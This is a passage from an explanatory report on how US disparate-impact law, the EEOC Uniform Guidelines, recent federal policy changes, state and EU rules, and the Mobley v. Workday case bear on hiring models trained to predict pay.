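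The Supreme Court created this kind of liability in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power had required workers to have a high school education or pass an intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The company lost even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate.

### The three steps of a disparate-impact case

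The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), sets out the sequence that Congress wrote into Title VII in 1991:

1. The worker shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
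3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

The first step depends on selection rates, so it needs no label. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, adopted the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978) with three other agencies. Under these guidelines, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate is generally evidence of adverse impact. When the lift company hired the best-paid 100 of its 1,000 applicants, one group's selection rate was 0.61 times the other's. If both groups had the same chance of a job, a gap this wide would arise about 1% of the time.

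The four-fifths rule is only a guide. If the company hired 6 of 50 applicants from A and 4 of 50 from B, the ratio would be 0.67, but the gap could easily be due to chance, and the Guidelines make an exception for small numbers. Under the Guidelines, a gap smaller than one-fifth can also count as adverse impact when it is statistically and practically significant.

Employers don't have to validate a method that has no adverse impact. A biased label can therefore escape scrutiny if the selection rates happen to look acceptable. In an earlier example, the company underpaid workers on commission but still hired more of them, because their pay varied so much with luck. If most of the commission workers were women, the selection rates would support a claim by men and none by the women whose work the label undervalued. (The women could still challenge their pay itself.)

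### Validating a score against pay

At the second step, an employer usually relies on a validity study. One common kind compares people's scores with a measure of their later job performance, which personnel researchers call the criterion. For a model trained with pay as its label, the obvious criterion is pay itself.

The Guidelines set several conditions for a criterion, and pay has trouble with most of them.

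| What a criterion should be | Pay at the lift company |
|---|---|
| A measure of important work behaviour or results | Pay also rewards seniority and working in the capital |
| Free of factors that unfairly alter one group's figures | Group B earns less for the same work |
| Independent of the selection score | Fails if managers look at the model's score when they set salaries |
| Based on people similar to the applicants | Payroll covers only people the company hired |

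An employer can use some criteria without a full job analysis if it shows that they matter to the business. The Guidelines' examples are production rate, error rate, lateness, absence and length of service. Pay isn't among them, but it could qualify because the list is open-ended. Supervisors' ratings are acceptable too, but they must be designed carefully because of the risk of bias discussed earlier.

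The statistical test is easier to pass. Scores generally count as related to a criterion if the correlation is significant at the 5% level. The lift company kept 80 technicians out of its training data, and a correlation of about 0.22 is significant with that many people. In the earlier example, its model's scores had a correlation of about 0.35 with pay, so they would pass.

This result places almost no limit on how well the score predicts performance. If r is the correlation between score and pay, and s is the correlation between pay and performance, then the correlation between score and performance can be anywhere in the range

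rs ± √((1 − r²)(1 − s²))

If the correlation between scores and pay (r) is 0.35 and the correlation between pay and performance (s) is 0.30, the correlation between scores and performance could be anywhere from −0.79 to almost 1. Even if s were 0.71, it could be anywhere from −0.41 to 0.91. With r at 0.35, s would need to be about 0.94 before we could be sure from these two correlations that higher scores went with better work.

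The extremes are unlikely. When luck caused half of the variation in pay and was unrelated to anything on a résumé, the same score had a correlation of 0.5 with performance. But that figure depends on an assumption about the errors in pay, and a study that uses only pay can't test it.

A large employer can pass the significance test with a nearly useless score. With 10,000 technicians, a correlation of 0.02 would be statistically significant. Under the EEOC's Guidelines, regulators are supposed to look closely at a selection method when the sample is large, the correlation is low and the adverse impact is large. The Guidelines also call for stronger evidence when an employer ranks applicants than when it only screens out the unqualified, if ranking has the greater adverse impact.

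Employers with many staff in one type of job may also have to study whether a score is unfair. The Guidelines define unfairness as a gap in scores between groups that does not match a gap in a measure of job performance. If the company uses pay as that measure, the study will show no unfairness, for the same reason that the fairness tests described earlier can miss a biased label.

### Albemarle and the supervisors' rankings

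The leading case on poor criteria is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975). Black workers at a North Carolina paper mill challenged two general ability tests that the mill required for skilled jobs. The trial court had accepted the mill's validity study, which compared workers' test scores with supervisors' rankings. The Supreme Court considered what an employer must show to prove that such tests are job related, and found four defects in the study.

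The results did not support both tests for all the kinds of work that required them. The supervisors' rankings were subjective, so nobody could know which aspects of performance they had in mind. The study concentrated on people near the top of the mill's job ladders, although new workers would start lower down. Everyone studied was white and experienced, while applicants were younger, mostly inexperienced and often not white.

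The Court's objection to the rankings also applies to salaries, even though a salary looks more exact. A payroll entry of $58,000 does not show how much of it a manager awarded for good repairs. The lift company also faces problems similar to the last two defects, because it can study third-year pay only for technicians it hired and kept for three years.

The trial court had also found that Black workers at the mill were "locked" into lower-paying job classifications. A model trained on the mill's pay records would have learned the effects of that segregation as differences in performance.

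### Arguing about pay in court

The lift company's best argument is that pay is a more serious judgement than the rankings in *Albemarle*. A supervisor can rank a friend highly without spending the company's money, but a raise costs the company money every month, so it has a reason to reserve raises for people who earn them. The company settled these salaries before anyone sued. The Guidelines accept length of service as a possible criterion, and pay is arguably closer to performance. In all six firms whose records Frederiksen and colleagues studied, better-rated employees tended to earn more. The company also has no other record of performance, so if the court rejects pay, the company would have to go back to recruiters' opinions.

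The challenger's best reply is that the company pays technicians in the capital more for the same repairs. Title VII requires a practice to be job related for the position in question, and accurate salary predictions show only that the company follows its pay scales, not that its highest-paid technicians are the best. The company also can't use group B's lower pay as evidence that group B does worse work, because the Guidelines call for particular care about bias in the criterion when groups differ on it.

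The reply is stronger under the Guidelines and *Albemarle*, unless the company has compared pay with a more direct measure of job performance. The blind test described earlier, of a few hundred technicians' repairs, would help the company far more than data on another thousand salaries.

The label matters again at the third step. Suppose half of group B's shortfall in pay comes from working at low-paying branches, and the challenger proposes removing branch differences from the pay figures. If nothing else changed, the company would hire about 56 people from A and 44 from B instead of 62 and 38, and the selection-rate ratio would rise from 0.61 to 0.78. The average performance of its hires would rise slightly, from 1.23 to 1.24.

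The company could still call this alternative less effective if it measures effectiveness by pay. Its original method picks the 100 applicants who would earn the most, so any other list must have lower average pay. To win, the challenger would then need evidence of performance that doesn't depend on pay.

Some corrections carry legal risk. Subtracting a branch's pay premium treats everyone at that branch alike, but adding $4,000 to the label of everyone in group B, or setting a different cut-off for them, uses group membership directly. Title VII forbids employers to adjust test scores or cut-offs by race or sex. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better on it. The Supreme Court ruled that this was disparate treatment, since the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case.

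### Inspecting the chosen outcome

The Court in *Albemarle* could not find out what the supervisors were thinking. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* that algorithms make it easier to establish how a choice was made. People may lie about why they chose someone, or may not know. A model's builder must specify an outcome, and a court can read that specification, examine the training data and rerun the model with an applicant's details changed. It can then work out how much of a gap between groups comes from the chosen outcome, the inputs or the training method, and how much from real differences between the groups.

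This holds only if the builder keeps the records and the court can obtain them, and Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require both. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem with health costs because they had that kind of access. With pay, inspecting the lift company's files would immediately show that the model predicts third-year salary. It would not show why managers set the salaries as they did, so part of the uncertainty about human motives would move from the hiring decision to the pay decision.

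Kleinberg and colleagues also argue that courts could sometimes let a model use race once they have checked the human choices behind it. Suppose teachers write weaker recommendations for Black students. A model that predicts college grades and is given each student's race can learn that these students do better than their letters suggest, and raise their scores. The argument depends on grades being a fair measure of success. If the model instead predicts biased pay, letting it use race does harm, because its predictions then reproduce the whole pay gap.

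### Federal policy in late 2026

The federal government is trying to narrow disparate-impact law. An executive order of April 2025 aimed to eliminate this liability as far as possible. On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, concluded that the EEOC's approach is unconstitutional. The office argues that nearly every hiring method affects some group more than another, so employers who fear lawsuits will balance their workforces by race, as New Haven tried to do. It also considers validation too burdensome, since the Guidelines list 34 essential items of documentation for a study that compares scores with a criterion.

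On one reading of employment law, selection methods such as aptitude tests are "presumptively job-related", and only those with no plausible connection to the job can create liability. The worker must prove that the practice itself caused the gap between groups and that an alternative would work just as well at no greater cost, and loses if the alternative's effectiveness is reasonably debatable.

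The opinion does not discuss pay as a criterion, but a model trained on pay would probably pass this test. Pay has a plausible connection to performance, and without performance records almost any claim about an alternative is debatable. The lack of records mainly hurts the employer under the Guidelines, which require it to validate its method, but mainly hurts the applicant under the Office of Legal Counsel's reading.

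Courts don't have to adopt that reading. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) that the opinion lacks the force of law and that employers can still lose disparate-impact cases. In a response summarised in Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, former agency leaders object that the opinion relies heavily on a concurrence in *Ricci* that only Justice Scalia signed, and that the Supreme Court has for years treated the bans on disparate treatment and disparate impact as compatible. Charlotte Burrows, a former EEOC chair, defends the older test in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). She thinks the law should still require any screening device to measure what the job requires.

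The Guidelines were still in effect in June 2026, but the EEOC plans to withdraw them. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) lists projected dates of November 2026 for a final rule and January 2027 for it to take effect, and warns that such dates often slip. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. OPM, the federal government's personnel agency, has issued a rule removing references to the Guidelines from its hiring regulations.

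Withdrawing the Guidelines would remove the standard method of proving that a test is job related, but private plaintiffs could still sue under Title VII, and *Albemarle* would remain Supreme Court precedent. According to National Law Review, it is unclear whether courts would keep using the Guidelines' principles, so an employer that discards its validity studies may later need them.

### State, city and European rules

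Some states and cities are moving in the opposite direction. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that Connecticut's SB 5, which took effect on October 1, 2026, bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. In Connecticut, the lift company could not escape liability by saying that software produced the shortlist.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1,500 a day, though a state audit in December 2025 criticised the city's enforcement. The bias audits compare selection rates or scores by sex and race. Like the first step of a disparate-impact case, they can reveal a gap between groups, but an employer can complete the audit without showing that its tool predicts job performance.

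The European Union's AI Act comes closer to regulating the label. It classes software that filters applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Article 10 requires the provider to use data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors for the intended purpose. The provider must also address its assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure, and possible biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. The lift company would therefore have to state explicitly that it assumes third-year pay measures job performance. Developers of hiring software seldom state such assumptions.

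These duties were due to apply to employment systems from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2, 2027, at the latest. Providers therefore need to check which date is in force.

### Mobley v. Workday

The most closely watched American case on hiring software is *Mobley v. Workday*, in a federal court in California. Derek Mobley and three other job applicants claim that Workday's screening tools discriminated against them and people like them on the basis of race, sex, age and disability. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, the EEOC supported Mobley earlier in the case, citing guidance on hiring algorithms that it later deleted.

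In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which applicants can choose to join. HR Dive reports that in March 2026 she rejected Workday's argument that the federal age-discrimination law does not protect job applicants. The age claim is less exposed to the changes in federal policy because neither the Uniform Guidelines nor the June 2026 opinion covers age.

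On June 22, 2026, Lin refused to dismiss most of the claims that Workday had challenged. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood of the law firm Duane Morris, summarises the order. The claims under California's anti-discrimination law survived because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Under that law, Workday can be directly liable for its part in screening, whether or not its customers are liable. Lin dismissed one plaintiff's claim of bias against Asian Americans and struck out a theory about Workday's hiring of its own staff, because the plaintiffs had added both without permission. The order did not decide whether the software discriminates.

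Workday is now trying to stop the applicants from suing as a group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two filings from November 10. In one, Workday opposes nationwide classes that it says could include millions of applicants to hundreds of employers. In the other, it asks Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and says there is no evidence that its AI scored them. Mills reports that the hearing on the age collective is set for March 9, 2027, and Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports a class-action hearing the same month.

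The training label does not appear to be in dispute so far. The plaintiffs' proxy argument concerns features. They say the software can infer illness from signs such as medical leave and reject people on that basis. Workday says that one of the three challenged tools compares a résumé with a job posting, another measures how well an application matches a vacancy, and the third finds past applicants for recruiters. Its descriptions do not mention pay or any other record of how people did after they were hired.

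Workday also says that two companies built the three tools and trained them on different data. If the plaintiffs prove a disparate impact, the court may have to consider separately whether each tool is job related. What each tool learned to predict would then be important evidence.
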